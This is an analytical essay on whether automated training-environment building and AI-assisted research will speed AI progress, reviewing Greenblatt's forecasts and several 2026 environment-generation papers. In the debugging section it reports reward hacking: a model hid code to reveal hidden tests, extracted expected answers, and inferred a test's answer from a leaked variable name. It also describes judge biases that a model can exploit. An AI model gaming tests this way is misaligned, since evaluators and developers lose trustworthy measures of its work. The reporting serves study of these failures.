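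LeCun also co-wrote *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a more general way to judge AI, by how quickly it adapts to new tasks instead of how many it can already do. He and his colleagues don't object to specialized systems, and expect them to outperform general ones with the same resources. By this measure, a company whose agents could build an environment and train a specialist within days might count as a fast learner, even if each of its models learned slowly.

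A system that passed any of these tests would refute the critics only if it used known methods, and would prove them right if it passed because somebody had found a better learning algorithm. Outsiders may not be able to tell which had happened, because labs publish little about how they train their best models. For example, if a lab released an AI that learned Patel's editing preferences over six months but kept the method secret, both sides could claim that it supported their view.

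## The case that automation will not speed progress beyond its trend

Routine engineering could close one gap after another and still leave AI progress no faster than it is now. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, takes this view in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (September 2025). He accepts that better training environments will drive a substantial part of progress. But he thinks they have already been doing so throughout the existing trend, so further improvements should continue the trend without making it steeper.

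He was answering people who argued that AI companies had used a lot of computing power on reinforcement learning but had trained in poor environments, because good ones were hard to get quickly. They expected the first large run with good environments to push abilities well above the trend.

### Why a steady trend needs many advances

AI progress would be fast even if it only stayed on trend. One common measure of the trend is the "time horizon" used by METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do. It is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Extending the trend from September 2025, Greenblatt projected that within three years AI systems could do half of all month-long tasks that are self-contained and easy to check.

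He argues that such a trend combines many hard-won advances. Suppose the time horizon quadruples each year because of four advances, each of which multiplies it by about 1.4. The team behind one of them sees a 40% gain from its own work and may expect the curve to turn upward. But it takes four gains of that size every year just to stay on trend. If better environments doubled the horizon and the other three advances still arrived, growth would rise above the trend, to about 5.7-fold that year instead of fourfold.

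So promising new ideas are not a sign of acceleration, though a lack of them would be a reason to expect a slowdown. Greenblatt thinks companies have kept finding such ideas because the effort they put into finding advances has grown exponentially.

He counts perhaps two massive breaks from the trend in about 20 years: deep learning at scale, starting with the image-recognition network AlexNet, and possibly large-scale pre-training, starting with GPT-1. He thinks reinforcement learning probably pushed 2025 somewhat above trend, but not far enough to count as a third break. One reader of the essay replied that both breaks came mainly from hardware, first from moving neural networks onto graphics chips and then from linking thousands of chips together. If so, neither is a clear case of a new algorithm breaking the trend.

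### When an input is already counted

Greenblatt says that improvements to environments are "priced in", meaning that the trend already reflects them. This is true only if environments were improving while the trend was measured and further improvement at the same pace brings the same gain. If spending on environments doubled every year during that period, another doubling wouldn't steepen the trend. A tenfold rise in one year could, unless the money came from something nearly as useful. A discovery that made the spending much more effective could too.

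Companies disclose so little that outsiders can't easily check either condition. The argument is also testable only if someone specifies the trend beforehand. Otherwise, if the curve stays straight, anyone can say afterwards that the latest advance was already counted in it.

Whether automation speeds progress beyond its trend depends heavily on which trend is used. *METR Time Horizons* contrasts a doubling time of 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025 with an older trend of seven months. Reinforcement learning may already have pushed progress above the older trend, but developers have to keep finding improvements at the faster rate just to stay on the newer one.

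### Greenblatt's replies to his critics

Some critics say that companies neglected the quality of environments until recently, so most of the gains are still to come. Greenblatt replies that companies are always moving effort to wherever it seems most useful, and that these moves help produce the trend. If an engineer adds five units of progress by building environments but would have added four by improving pre-training data, the move adds only one. He allows that environments might be a far better use of effort than anything else, but he saw little public evidence of this.

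This reply assumes that companies find the best use of their effort fairly quickly. Some readers doubted this, since AI companies are short of people and ways to test ideas. One estimated that Google took more than two years to match OpenAI's chatbots, although the value of doing so was obvious. Such delays make it more plausible that companies had neglected environments, but they also suggest that the gains would arrive over several years.

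Greenblatt expected spending on environments to rise. He guessed that OpenAI's total spending in 2025 would be about $30 billion, and thought a company might reasonably put a twentieth of its budget into environments. Even $1 billion would buy a million environments at $1,000 each. He expected this to take time if people did most of the work, and he thought learning what makes a good environment might matter more than the money.

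Other critics expect a sudden change once AI systems can build good environments for themselves. Greenblatt replied that AI systems would be able to help people build mediocre environments long before they could build good ones alone, and that this help was probably already having some effect in 2025. He saw no reason to expect a sudden change, especially within the following year.

Another objection is that companies have been botching their largest training runs, which would mean that competent engineering could produce large gains by fixing the mistakes. Greenblatt agrees that companies make these mistakes but expects them to continue, because companies keep moving to larger scales and new clusters of chips and get only one or a few attempts at each. By the time they have learned to train well at one scale, they are already trying a bigger one.

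He also argues that the possible gain is limited. A company that kept failing at full scale could train with a quarter of the computing power until it had solved the problems, so mistakes are unlikely to reduce its effective computing power by more than a factor of four. He equates that factor with about half a year of progress. Fixing the mistakes once would therefore bring progress forward by half a year at most, and it would then continue at its old rate. To speed up the trend itself, developers would have to keep reducing the share of computing power they waste.

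The last objection concerned rumours that OpenAI had found a much better way to grade answers, which had helped its model reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Greenblatt guessed that the advance was real but worth less than three months of progress in software engineering. Google DeepMind had done about as well, probably without the new grading method, and checking written proofs is a different problem from checking software. He thought better grading could still help with work that tests measure poorly, such as writing code that is easy to understand.

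### How a gradual effect could still bend the trend

Greenblatt's reply about thresholds is convincing on how the effect begins, but an effect that starts gradually can still become large. Suppose people's working hours set the pace of environment building, and agents do their share of the work almost instantly. Environment building then goes about 1.1 times as fast when agents do 10% of the work, twice as fast at 50%, and ten times as fast at 90%. The agents' share rises by 40 percentage points each time, with no threshold, yet most of the acceleration comes from the second increase. In practice, the shortage of chips for testing environments would reduce the effect.

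AI labour also differs from ordinary inputs such as money because it improves as the models improve. Better models can build better environments for training still better models. Greenblatt accepted that this loop could make progress faster than exponential, but he didn't expect it to affect overall progress much.

One commenter found this puzzling because building environments is a central part of AI research. The commenter estimated that data and environments make up about a third of that research. If automating AI research could greatly speed up progress, as Greenblatt believes, then automating a third of it should speed up progress somewhat.

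That figure is a guess, but it gives a sense of scale. If agents halved the time needed for that third, research as a whole would go 1.2 times as fast, and if they cut it to zero, 1.5 times as fast. This may be how both of Greenblatt's statements can be true, since a noisy measure could easily hide a speed-up of 1.2 for a year or two, even though it would be a departure from the trend.

Such a departure doesn't require a runaway process. The loop sustains itself only if each round of improvement adds more than the growing difficulty of research takes away. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to do this. But automating AI research can speed up progress even with a weaker loop, a point that Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* credits to Greenblatt.

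### What Greenblatt has changed since 2025

In September 2025 Greenblatt thought AI systems would struggle to build good environments mostly by themselves. He guessed that engineers took a few days to build a new class of environment, so an agent would need to complete 24-hour tasks at least 80% of the time. He expected that in about three years, around autumn 2028. Two months later, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he was still sceptical of Anthropic's much earlier date for very powerful AI.

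In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), published in April, he raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He had expected progress to be a little slower in 2026 than in 2025, but now expected it to be much faster.

Several new models had beaten Greenblatt's expectations. He had also seen agents complete software projects that would take a person months or years, when the results were easy to check. An agent can write tests for such a project and correct its work until they pass, so it can usually recover from its mistakes. He had expected time horizons on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's, but they now looked about 20 times as long.

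Better environments were not among the main reasons he gave, although he did raise his opinion of what reinforcement learning could achieve. He expected a large increase in training compute during 2026, mostly for pre-training. He was also unsure whether agents excelled at building environments. It isn't easy to check whether an environment is reasonable, and he didn't know how much harm many flawed ones would do.

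He still thought that AI help was having only a modest effect on overall progress. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) puts the speed-up at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times for engineering but only 1.15 to 1.2 times for AI progress as a whole. A few days later, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* set out a formula that explains the difference:

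research speed = (labour speed)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

Each quantity is a multiple of what it would be without AI help. If AI makes all of a company's staff 1.55 times as fast, which was Greenblatt's best guess for Anthropic, and computing power stays the same, research goes about 1.27 times as fast. He attributes two-thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress goes about 1.18 times as fast. To double the rate of progress, AI would have to make staff about 5.3 times as fast. He is uncertain about the exponents, and plausible alternatives would change these estimates considerably.

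By August 2026 he was more positive about environment building itself. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, he told Patel that AI systems were "actually pretty good" at making environments when they had some sense of what was wanted. He believed companies were already using huge amounts of AI labour for this. His 2025 forecast had defined mostly autonomous building as people making suggestions and AI systems carrying them out. His August description comes close to that, about two years earlier than he had forecast, though he didn't say the results were high quality.

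Greenblatt also told Patel that environments had improved since 2024 mainly because developers had learned which ones to build and how to structure them, with AI doing much of the building. He gave far less credit to hiring more human experts. This is consistent with his 2025 essay, but it also means that companies were already using the loop he had expected to matter little.

He expected full automation of AI research in about 2030 or 2031, followed by perhaps four or five years' worth of progress in one year. So he expects automation to break the trend eventually. He still disagrees with people who expect a jump from better environments about when the break will come and whether environments alone can cause it.

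Evidence of an earlier break in the trend came in November 2026. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, and credited AI help with about 80% of the speed-up. That is far above Greenblatt's April estimate, although models had improved in the six months between the two, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%. METR also concluded that new data might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted. If "new data" includes environments, this supports Greenblatt's original claim that better environments alone wouldn't break the trend, even if AI help with research as a whole has now broken it at one company.

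## Can AI systems build good training environments?

In August 2026 Greenblatt thought AI systems were already good at making environments when they had some sense of what was wanted. Published experiments support him on quantity. AI systems can generate working environments by the thousand, and small and medium-sized models improve after practising in them. The evidence on quality is more mixed. Researchers who inspected samples of generated environments found faults in most of them, and the clearest training gains come from models far weaker than the best ones.

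### How an automatic pipeline works

A pipeline that generates training environments follows roughly the same steps as a software team. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Agent World Model, in which OpenAI's GPT-5 carries out nearly all the steps. The first step is to write specifications. GPT-5 takes the names of 100 popular websites and writes descriptions of 1,000 applications, such as an online shop or a travel planner, and a filter removes near-duplicates. If too many duplicates get through, the model being trained practises on the same few kinds of application and learns habits that fail elsewhere.

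GPT-5 then writes ten tasks for each application. In an online shop, one task might be to cancel an order that hasn't shipped. If a task's wording is ambiguous, a sensible attempt can score zero because the grader checks for a different interpretation.

The tasks determine what the simulated state must contain. GPT-5 designs a database and fills it with sample records, including the order to be cancelled. If it omits the order, every attempt fails and the model being trained learns nothing from the task. A subtler mistake is to make the data too simple. If the shop has only one customer named Garcia, the model being trained can get full marks without checking which Garcia is asking.

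The next step is to write the tools the model uses to read and change the database. An average environment has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code. If the cancellation tool crashes on orders with two items, the model gets a low score for the right action and becomes less likely to take it again.

The grader compares the database before and after the attempt. A poorly written grader might check only that the right order now has the status "cancelled", and so give full marks to a model that cancelled all the customer's orders.

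The pipeline then checks validity by running each piece of code. If the code crashes, the pipeline sends the error message back to GPT-5 for up to five attempts at a repair. This catches code that doesn't run, but not code that runs and does the wrong thing, such as a tool that refunds the wrong amount.

A developer can then filter the tasks by difficulty, keeping those that the model solves only some of the time. This removes impossible tasks, along with good tasks that are too hard for now. It doesn't remove tasks with a loophole that the model sometimes finds, because they produce the same mix of passes and failures as tasks where the model is learning the skill.

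Training comes last. The update treats every score as correct, so any error that has survived the earlier steps now changes the model's weights.

### What models learned from generated environments

Wang and colleagues trained three open models from the Qwen3 family on 526 of their 1,000 environments. They then tested the models on three benchmarks that the pipeline hadn't used as templates. The table gives each model's score before and after training, in per cent.

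| Benchmark | 4 billion weights | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions correctly (BFCLv3) | 54.9 → 64.5 | 53.8 → 65.9 | 61.3 → 70.2 |
| Customer-service conversations (τ²-Bench) | 15.8 → 22.6 | 26.4 → 33.5 | 36.7 → 39.0 |
| Tasks on real online services (MCP-Universe) | 6.2 → 6.7 | 6.7 → 11.2 | 8.4 → 12.3 |

All nine scores rose, though some only slightly. The variety of environments mattered a great deal. With only ten environments, the smallest model performed much worse than before training, probably because it learned the quirks of those ten. It improved substantially with 100 environments and further with 526.

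Running the environments with ordinary code also helped. When GPT-5 improvised each tool's response instead, using the same tasks, the 8-billion-parameter model's function-calling score fell slightly, to 52.5%. A database keeps a record of each order the model places in a simulated shop, but improvised responses can leave out an order it has just placed.

The gains were mostly on easy tasks. On function calling, the 8-billion-parameter model improved by 27 percentage points on tasks that needed the fewest calls, but by only one point on those that needed the most. After training, the model's score also fell from 76% to 71% on cases that test whether it invents tool calls it shouldn't make. Wang and colleagues think the likely cause is their scoring rule, which penalized any step that wasn't a properly formatted tool call. None of the generated tasks called for a refusal, so the model couldn't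 learn from them when to refuse.

EnvScaler, a rival pipeline with 191 environments, shows how much the choice of benchmark can matter. Its 8-billion-parameter model did better on customer service, scoring 39%, but its function-calling score fell from 54% to 37%. EnvScaler builds its environments around existing task sets, and Wang and colleagues suspect that some of them overlap with the customer-service benchmark.

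In these experiments, GPT-5 built the environments and helped grade the attempts of much weaker models. A company training the world's best model has no stronger model to do this, so the results don't show that the best model could build useful environments for its own training.

Evidence from leading developers is harder to assess. According to Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek generated thousands of executable environments for its V3.2 model, and the Qwen Tongyi team built a similar pipeline to produce worked examples for models to imitate. Neither released its pipeline or its environments, so outsiders can't check their quality or measure how much they contributed.

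### Building environments for a diagnosed weakness

When a model trains on general tasks, much of the effort goes to things it can already do. To close a particular gap, a developer first has to find out what the model lacks. *TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) automated this step too.

Their system starts by having the model attempt a set of tasks, such as changing a flight booking. An analysing agent reads the successful and failed rollouts and draws up a list of abilities that the tasks seem to need. It then goes through the rollouts again, marking each ability as present, lacking or not needed. For each ability, the system calculates

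gap = (share of failed rollouts that lack the ability) − (share of successful rollouts that lack it)

and counts only the rollouts in which the task needed the ability. For example, the model might change bookings without first checking whether the fare allows changes. If it skipped this check in 60% of the relevant failures and 15% of the relevant successes, the gap would be 45 points. TRACE keeps an ability if the gap is at least 20 points and the ability was missing in at least 10% of all failures.

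Comparing failures with successes filters out habits common to both, but a habit that is more common in failures may not cause them. Long tasks, for example, might lead to both more skipped checks and more failures for other reasons, in which case practising the check would help less than the comparison suggests. The diagnosis is at least repeatable. The agent identified three weaknesses in all ten separate analyses: reasoning over structured data, finishing tasks with many steps, and checking preconditions. It identified a fourth, making precise tool calls, in eight.

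A second agent then writes an environment for each missing ability. The environment keeps the original tools and rules but makes success depend mainly on that ability. For structured data, the task might be to find one flight among many similar records. A random seed sets the names, records and other details, so one program can produce many different tasks. The program also produces the correct final database, which the grader compares with the one the model leaves behind.

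Practice is more informative when each task isolates one ability. If a booking task needs four abilities and the model uses each one correctly half the time, independently of the others, it will complete the task in about 6% of attempts. On a task that needs one of those abilities, it will succeed 50% of the time, which is the rate at which it learns the most from scored attempts. Failure on the simpler task also shows which ability is weak, instead of leaving four possible causes.

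The system trains a separate adapter in each environment. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, here about 5% of the model's size, that changes the model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. A small routing network then selects an adapter for each token. Whether separately trained abilities add up to general ability is another question.

Kang and colleagues tested TRACE on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights. They used the airline and retail tasks from τ²-Bench, as well as SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source software. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

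| Method | Customer service | Software repair |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 32.9 | 26.0 |
| Imitating public agent rollouts | 32.3 | 30.2 |
| Practising in the benchmark's own environment | 37.8 | not reported |
| Agent World Model's general environments | 38.4 | not reported |
| Describing the missing abilities in the prompt | 39.6 | 31.0 |
| Reinforcement learning method for software (SWE-RL) | not applicable | 32.6 |
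| TRACE, one ability | 40.3 | 36.6 |
| TRACE, all abilities | 48.2 | 41.0 |

The customer-service test has only 164 tasks, so the rise from 32.9% to 48.2% means the model solved 79 tasks instead of 54. After training on one ability, the model solved just one more task than it did without training when the prompt described the missing abilities. After training on all four, it solved 14 more. TRACE's advantage on this test therefore depends on combining several environments.

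The software result is better evidence of a general improvement, because Kang and colleagues diagnosed and trained the model on a separate collection of coding tasks. But Qwen3.6-27B, a newer and stronger model, gained only about a third as much as the older model on software repair, improving from 68.0% to 73.2%.

TRACE resembles the procedure supporters of the labour argument have in mind, but it needs information about which attempts failed. In both tests, an existing grader provided this. An assistant in an unfamiliar office would first have to work out whether it had done the job properly.

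### When a model redesigns its own practice

A model can also redesign the environment it practices in. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) used the same underlying model for the tasks and the redesign, so any gain couldn't come from a stronger model's help. The system starts with an environment that people have built and changes the conditions around it, leaving the original grader in place.

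In one of their examples, a household simulation, the task is to put a clean mug on the desk. If the model always succeeds, the system can hide the mug in a drawer or shorten the description of the room so that the model has to look around. If the model keeps failing, the system can clean the mug in advance. The model then tries again under the new conditions, and the system keeps, revises or rejects the change based on the results. This catches changes that make the task impossible.

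Most of the tests in EnvHarness gave the model short written lessons instead of changing its weights. The researchers extracted these lessons, such as "run the failing test before and after a fix", from the practice rollouts and supplied relevant ones when the model worked on new tasks. They compared lessons from three kinds of environment, including those generated by an existing pipeline for each benchmark. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs.

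| Benchmark | No lessons | Human-built environments | Generated environments | Human-built, redesigned by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 61.7 | 62.4 | 62.6 | 68.3 |
| Web tasks (WebArena) | 38.7 | 38.5 | 39.6 | 41.6 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 47.7 | 49.9 | 50.1 | 52.6 |

Generated environments did about as well as human-built ones on all three benchmarks, but neither kind helped much, which weakens the evidence that they are equally good. When Huang and colleagues increased the number of environments to 300 on software repair, the success rate reached 52.1% with human-built environments and 50.4% with generated ones. Redesigned environments raised it to 54.8%.

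In a smaller test, the researchers did train the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model. Training in the redesigned environments instead of the originals raised its success rate on familiar kinds of household task from 81.4% to 87.9%. On unfamiliar kinds, the rate fell from 89.6% to 88.8%, and in a shopping simulation it rose from 66.0% to 67.4%. So a model can improve its own training environments, but these results give little sign that the benefit extends to new kinds of task.

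EnvHarness and TRACE come close to comparing AI-built environments with expert-built ones on the same target. In TRACE, training in the generated environments beat training in the benchmark's own human-built environment by ten percentage points. But people designed these benchmarks to measure ability, and an environment designed for teaching might look different. A fairer test would have a team of experts and an agent each build environments for the same capability gap, train a copy of the same model on each set, and compare the copies on new tasks.

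### Telling hard tasks from broken ones

A model can score zero on a task because the task is hard or because it is broken. Wang and colleagues found that between 24% and 28% of their tasks, depending on the model, went unsolved throughout training, which they take as a sign that the tasks were challenging. But some were probably impossible. When two other models reviewed 100 of the environments, one judged that faults made 11.5% of the tasks unsolvable, and the other judged that they made 14% unsolvable.

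The same reviewers found at least one bug in 74% and 83% of the environments. Many bugs affected only unusual inputs, and environment errors occurred at a rate of about 4% during training, so most bugs were less serious than these percentages suggest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote environment code that ran more often than GPT-5's (99% of the time compared with 87%), but slightly more of its environments had bugs (89% compared with 83%). In their survey of environment engineering, Li and colleagues describe methods for checking correctness as well established and say that variety, complexity and realism need more research. The bug counts suggest that having such methods doesn't guarantee correct environments.

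In *AutoGym*, Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin (2026) try to prevent impossible tasks by writing the solution first. In one of their examples, a manager asks an assistant whether suppliers in the Asia-Pacific region are "hitting the mark this quarter". The solution specifies that a good answer must show that 78 of 96 deliveries (81.25%) arrived on time, which is below the 90% target. The system then builds a database around this solution and adds traps: an 85% target that applies to a different measure, and a delivery log that shows only 50 rows at a time. Finally, it recalculates the correct answer from the finished database, in case something changed along the way.

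This helps answer the objection that a model can't write tasks beyond its own ability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated the tasks, and the researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model, on them. In the harder of two settings, Opus's average score was below 0.3 on 39% of the tasks, compared with 21.5% of 300 tasks that human experts had written for the same tools and only 4% of tasks from Agent World Model.

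A writer who knows where the information is hidden can easily create a search task that a better searcher would fail. But the difficulty comes from finding and reconciling information, so the method wouldn't help a model write tasks about recognizing macrophages if it can't recognize them itself.

More hard tasks don't necessarily mean more learning. Opus had middling scores (between 0.3 and 0.8) on 10% of the tasks in the harder setting, 12% of the experts' tasks, and 35% of those in the easier setting. A model learns most when its success is uncertain, so the easier setting might well have taught Opus more.

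Noronha and colleagues also show that much of the apparent difficulty of tasks comes from faults. Before repair, about 200 of the 350 tasks in the harder setting (57%) were hard for Opus. Three rounds of automatic repair left 280 usable tasks, of which about 109 were hard. Nearly half of the hard tasks disappeared, either because fixing them made them easier or because the system couldn't fix them. A developer who selected unrepaired tasks for difficulty would have collected many broken ones.

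Human inspectors then checked every remaining task, but an error seems to have survived in one of the published examples. The task is to find which schools fall short of an 85% target for completing evaluations on time. According to the data sheet, one school completed 20 of its 24 evaluations on time, which is 83.3%, but the sheet lists the rate as 84.6%. The grader's reference answer is a shortfall of 0.4 points, with a tolerance of 0.5 points. A model that copies the rate from the sheet passes, while one that recalculates it reports a shortfall of 1.7 points and fails, so training on this task would teach a model not to check the figures it finds.

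The inspectors had confirmed that the answer was reachable, that no trap blocked every route to it, and that the grader matched the purpose of the task, but a wrong percentage can pass all three checks.

AutoGym provides little evidence about training. Noronha and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter model for 500 steps on 600 generated instruction-following tasks, and its score on those tasks rose steadily. They report no score on separate tasks, so the model may have become more skilled, learned to exploit the graders, or both.

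Cheap environments can also look better than they are. *ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li et al., 2026) generated 1,040 environments for office-assistant agents for $80, or about 8 cents each. A judging model rated the generated tasks slightly higher for clarity and coherence than 104 human-written ones. The researchers attribute the difference in coherence partly to the format, because the judge could see how the generated tasks would be scored but couldn't inspect the grading code of the human-written ones.

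ClawEnvKit uses a language model to judge whether each task is feasible, but that judgment is much weaker evidence than a successful solution. Li and colleagues used the environments only to test agents, so their results show that an AI system can produce tidy, varied tests very cheaply, but not that a model would learn much from training on them.

### Grading work that no program can check

A program can compare two databases, but it can't easily judge whether a report is persuasive or an email is tactful. For such tasks, developers often write a list of criteria, called a rubric, and have another model apply it. Judging models have known biases. They tend to favour longer answers and answers that resemble their own, and the order in which two answers appear can affect which one they choose. A model in training can raise its score by exploiting these biases without doing better work.

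Even a small rate of grading mistakes can matter a lot on hard tasks. Suppose a grader passes every good attempt and wrongly passes 5% of the bad ones. If the model succeeds half the time, about 95% of the passed attempts are good. If it succeeds 2% of the time, only 29% are, so training mostly reinforces bad attempts that the grader wrongly passed. Training aimed at a capability gap is especially vulnerable because the model rarely succeeds at those tasks.

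Wang and colleagues trained the same models with different graders to compare the graders' effects. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 54.9% on function calling before training. Its score fell to 51.9% after training with a judge that read only the rollout, and rose to 55.7% with code that checked only the database and the final answer. It rose most, to 64.5%, when the judge read both the rollout and a report from the code about what had changed in the database.

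Using the judge alone harmed larger models less, and it raised the 14-billion-parameter model's function-calling score by about four points. Adding the code's report still gave better results at all three sizes. Checking with code alone worked poorly because the environments were imperfect. When a tool timed out, for example, a rigid check could fail a model that had acted correctly, whereas a judge could use the rollout to determine what had happened.

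This mixed approach works when at least part of the task leaves a record that a program can check. ClawEnvKit also grades agents from the server's log of their actions, so an agent gets no credit for claiming to have sent an email it didn't send, and it limits the judging model's share of the score to 55%. AutoGym's graders also rely partly on a model's judgement for open-ended answers, and Noronha and colleagues regard removing this dependence as an unsolved problem.

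Researchers often defend using models as judges by showing that their verdicts are consistent. In Wang and colleagues' test, three models each judged the same 100 attempts five times. Two verdicts by GPT-5.1 on the same attempt agreed 95.5% of the time, compared with 88.1% for the open model Qwen3.5. This consistency rules out much random error, but a judge that always mistakes confident writing for good writing would also be consistent.

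Software has a milder form of the same problem. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions can pass a program's tests, but some are much better designed than others. Training only on test results doesn't reward better design, so a model may be left with a gap in design ability that its rising scores don't show.

When graders are unreliable, developers can instead train the model to imitate good examples. Barber and Denain's interviewees described training on individual good rollouts when these are easier to produce than a reliable grader. But someone still has to recognize a good rollout, and the model gets no practice recovering from its own mistakes.

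### The work people still do

In interviews that Barber and Denain published in early 2026, interviewees described checking as the main limit on growth. Startups could find experts to write tasks, but struggled to manage them and maintain quality as the numbers grew. One worry was that contractors paid for their expertise were secretly having language models write the tasks. Another was that making a grader resistant to reward hacking takes many rounds of testing.

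AI tools also made it easier to produce bad environments. One lab researcher said that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning that people have an AI system write a copy of a site and don't check the code properly. Interviewees thought that building an environment mostly required engineering skill, while writing good tasks required knowledge of the field, skill in prompting models and a sense of how people use a product. This supports critics who doubt that environment building is one general skill.

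Many of the interviewees sell environments, so they have a reason to emphasize how hard the work is. Their comments also predate some newer systems, including AutoGym, which was published in September 2026 and automates much of the repair they described. Models can also now write far more reliable code than they could when most of the interviewees learned to build environments.

In the published systems, people no longer write most of the tasks, but they still do other important work. Agent World Model needed little more than a list of websites to generate its environments, but when Noronha and colleagues reviewed 300 of its tasks by hand for their own comparison, they kept only 217. TRACE relied on existing benchmarks to identify failures, and EnvHarness relied on graders built by people. In ClawEnvKit, the user confirms the design of any new service, such as a simulated calendar. AutoGym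 needed a description of the field and the available tools, and people inspected every office task that it kept.

Inspection on that scale can't keep up with automatic generation. At ten minutes a task, checking a billion tasks would take about 83,000 people a full year. Checking one in a hundred would take about 830 people and give a good estimate of how many tasks were faulty, but nearly all the faulty ones would stay in the training set unless an automatic checker trained on the inspectors' findings could recognize them.

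## Can AI systems find out why a training run failed?

A training run can disappoint even when the environment is good, and someone then has to work out why. OpenAI tests its models on real bugs from its own research that took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. According to OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra, the strongest model the company had released by September 2026, solved 78% of them. This is good evidence that AI systems can do much of the routine repair work, but much weaker evidence that they would notice when a run with excellent scores has taught the model a useless trick.

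### How failures show themselves

Crashes are the easiest failures to notice, because the run stops and usually leaves an error message. A chip may run out of memory, or two pieces of software may be incompatible. Coding agents handle many of these faults well. In NVIDIA's *How to Run an Autoresearch Workflow with RL Agent Skills*, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using GPT-5.5, installed NVIDIA's reinforcement learning software on a rented machine and fixed errors until a training step completed. This took between 40 minutes and an hour. The agent gets quick, clear feedback on this kind of work because it can see whether each fix removed the error.

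Instability appears in the training statistics. The loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from what training rewards, should fall fairly smoothly, but sometimes it jumps within a few steps. The jump may happen because the updates are too large or because a batch of data is corrupt. An engineer can return to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before the jump, and rerun training from there, once with smaller updates and once without the suspect batch. If only removing the batch prevents the jump, the data is the likelier cause.

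A silent bug makes the model worse without stopping the run or making the loss look abnormal. For example, a data-loading program might drop the last line of every document. If the bug lowers the score from 50% to 45%, the developer may decide that a good idea is mediocre and abandon it, because nobody knows what score the correct run would have reached.

Some silent bugs break rules that a program can check. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes TrainCheck, a tool that observes working training programs and infers rules that hold in them, for example that copies of the same weights on different chips stay equal. It then checks new runs against those rules. The researchers reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one training step. But this kind of tool depends on the code behaving abnormally, so it can miss a grader that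 runs perfectly but rewards the wrong thing.

When a model exploits its environment, a failure can be scored as a success. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes examples from METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model in July 2026. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR was testing Sol, not training it, but a training run that scored such attempts as successes would have made the model more likely to repeat them.

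OpenAI found a subtler case in one of its biology tests. The model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, and was not told that exactly one would. Some interim versions of Astra worked this out from a variable name in the test environment that included "single_true". OpenAI discovered the leak by analysing records of the attempts, and retired the test partly because of it.

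### From symptom to confirmed cause

Suppose a developer trains a model on pivot-table tasks, and its success rate stalls at 30%, although a similar model reached 50% on an earlier set of tasks. Nothing has crashed and the loss looks normal. An agent investigating the run first checks what share of the groups of eight attempts scored all zeros, and finds that it is 70%, compared with 35% in the earlier run. Either the new tasks are too hard or something is wrong with the scoring.

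The agent sorts the zeros by task and finds that most come from tasks with very large workbooks. It opens 20 of these attempts, and 14 contain a correct pivot table. It then finds a possible cause in the grader's log. The grader gives Excel ten seconds to recalculate each workbook and returns a zero if Excel takes longer.

The agent can easily test this explanation by scoring the same 20 workbooks again with a limit of 60 seconds. If the time limit was the problem, the 14 correct workbooks should now pass and the other six should still fail. If all 20 pass, the grader has another fault.

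A successful test would show that the grader was wrong, but not that this was why training stalled. To establish the cause, the agent has to restart from a checkpoint before the stall and train two copies of the model, one with the old limit and one with the new. If only the copy with the new limit gets past 30%, the diagnosis is well supported. Training the copies takes chips, whereas reading logs takes mostly agent time, so developers may often skip the comparison and just apply the fix.

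OpenAI already has agents run a similar test in a security benchmark. A model must demonstrate a particular flaw in software that runs web pages, but the public grader couldn't reliably tell whether a demonstration depended on that flaw or another one. OpenAI had a second agent read the record of the attempt and check whether the demonstration stopped working when the relevant source files were repaired. Removing a suspected cause and checking the result gives stronger evidence than a plausible explanation does.

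NVIDIA reports a real case of an agent fixing a failed training effort, though without this kind of confirmation. Codex built an environment for teaching a small image-reading model to count coloured stars. In an earlier session, GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task, had not improved the model's accuracy. Codex proposed training on correct answers instead. The model counted the stars correctly in 16 of 64 test images before training, 50 after a short first run, 61 after training on 2,048 examples, and 62 after 4,096.

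The change worked, but NVIDIA describes no experiment that showed why GRPO had failed. A shortage of partial successes doesn't obviously explain the failure, because the untrained model already averaged about 0.7 out of 1 under a scoring rule that gave partial credit. Another possibility is that the GRPO runs were too short, or used too little data, to reveal anything. NVIDIA says Codex sometimes gets stuck in a loop of such experiments. If the GRPO runs were like that, Codex dropped a method that might have worked.

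Training on correct answers was easy here because the program that drew the stars also supplied the correct counts. If the next skill has a reliable grader but no worked answers, the developer would need to know what went wrong with GRPO.

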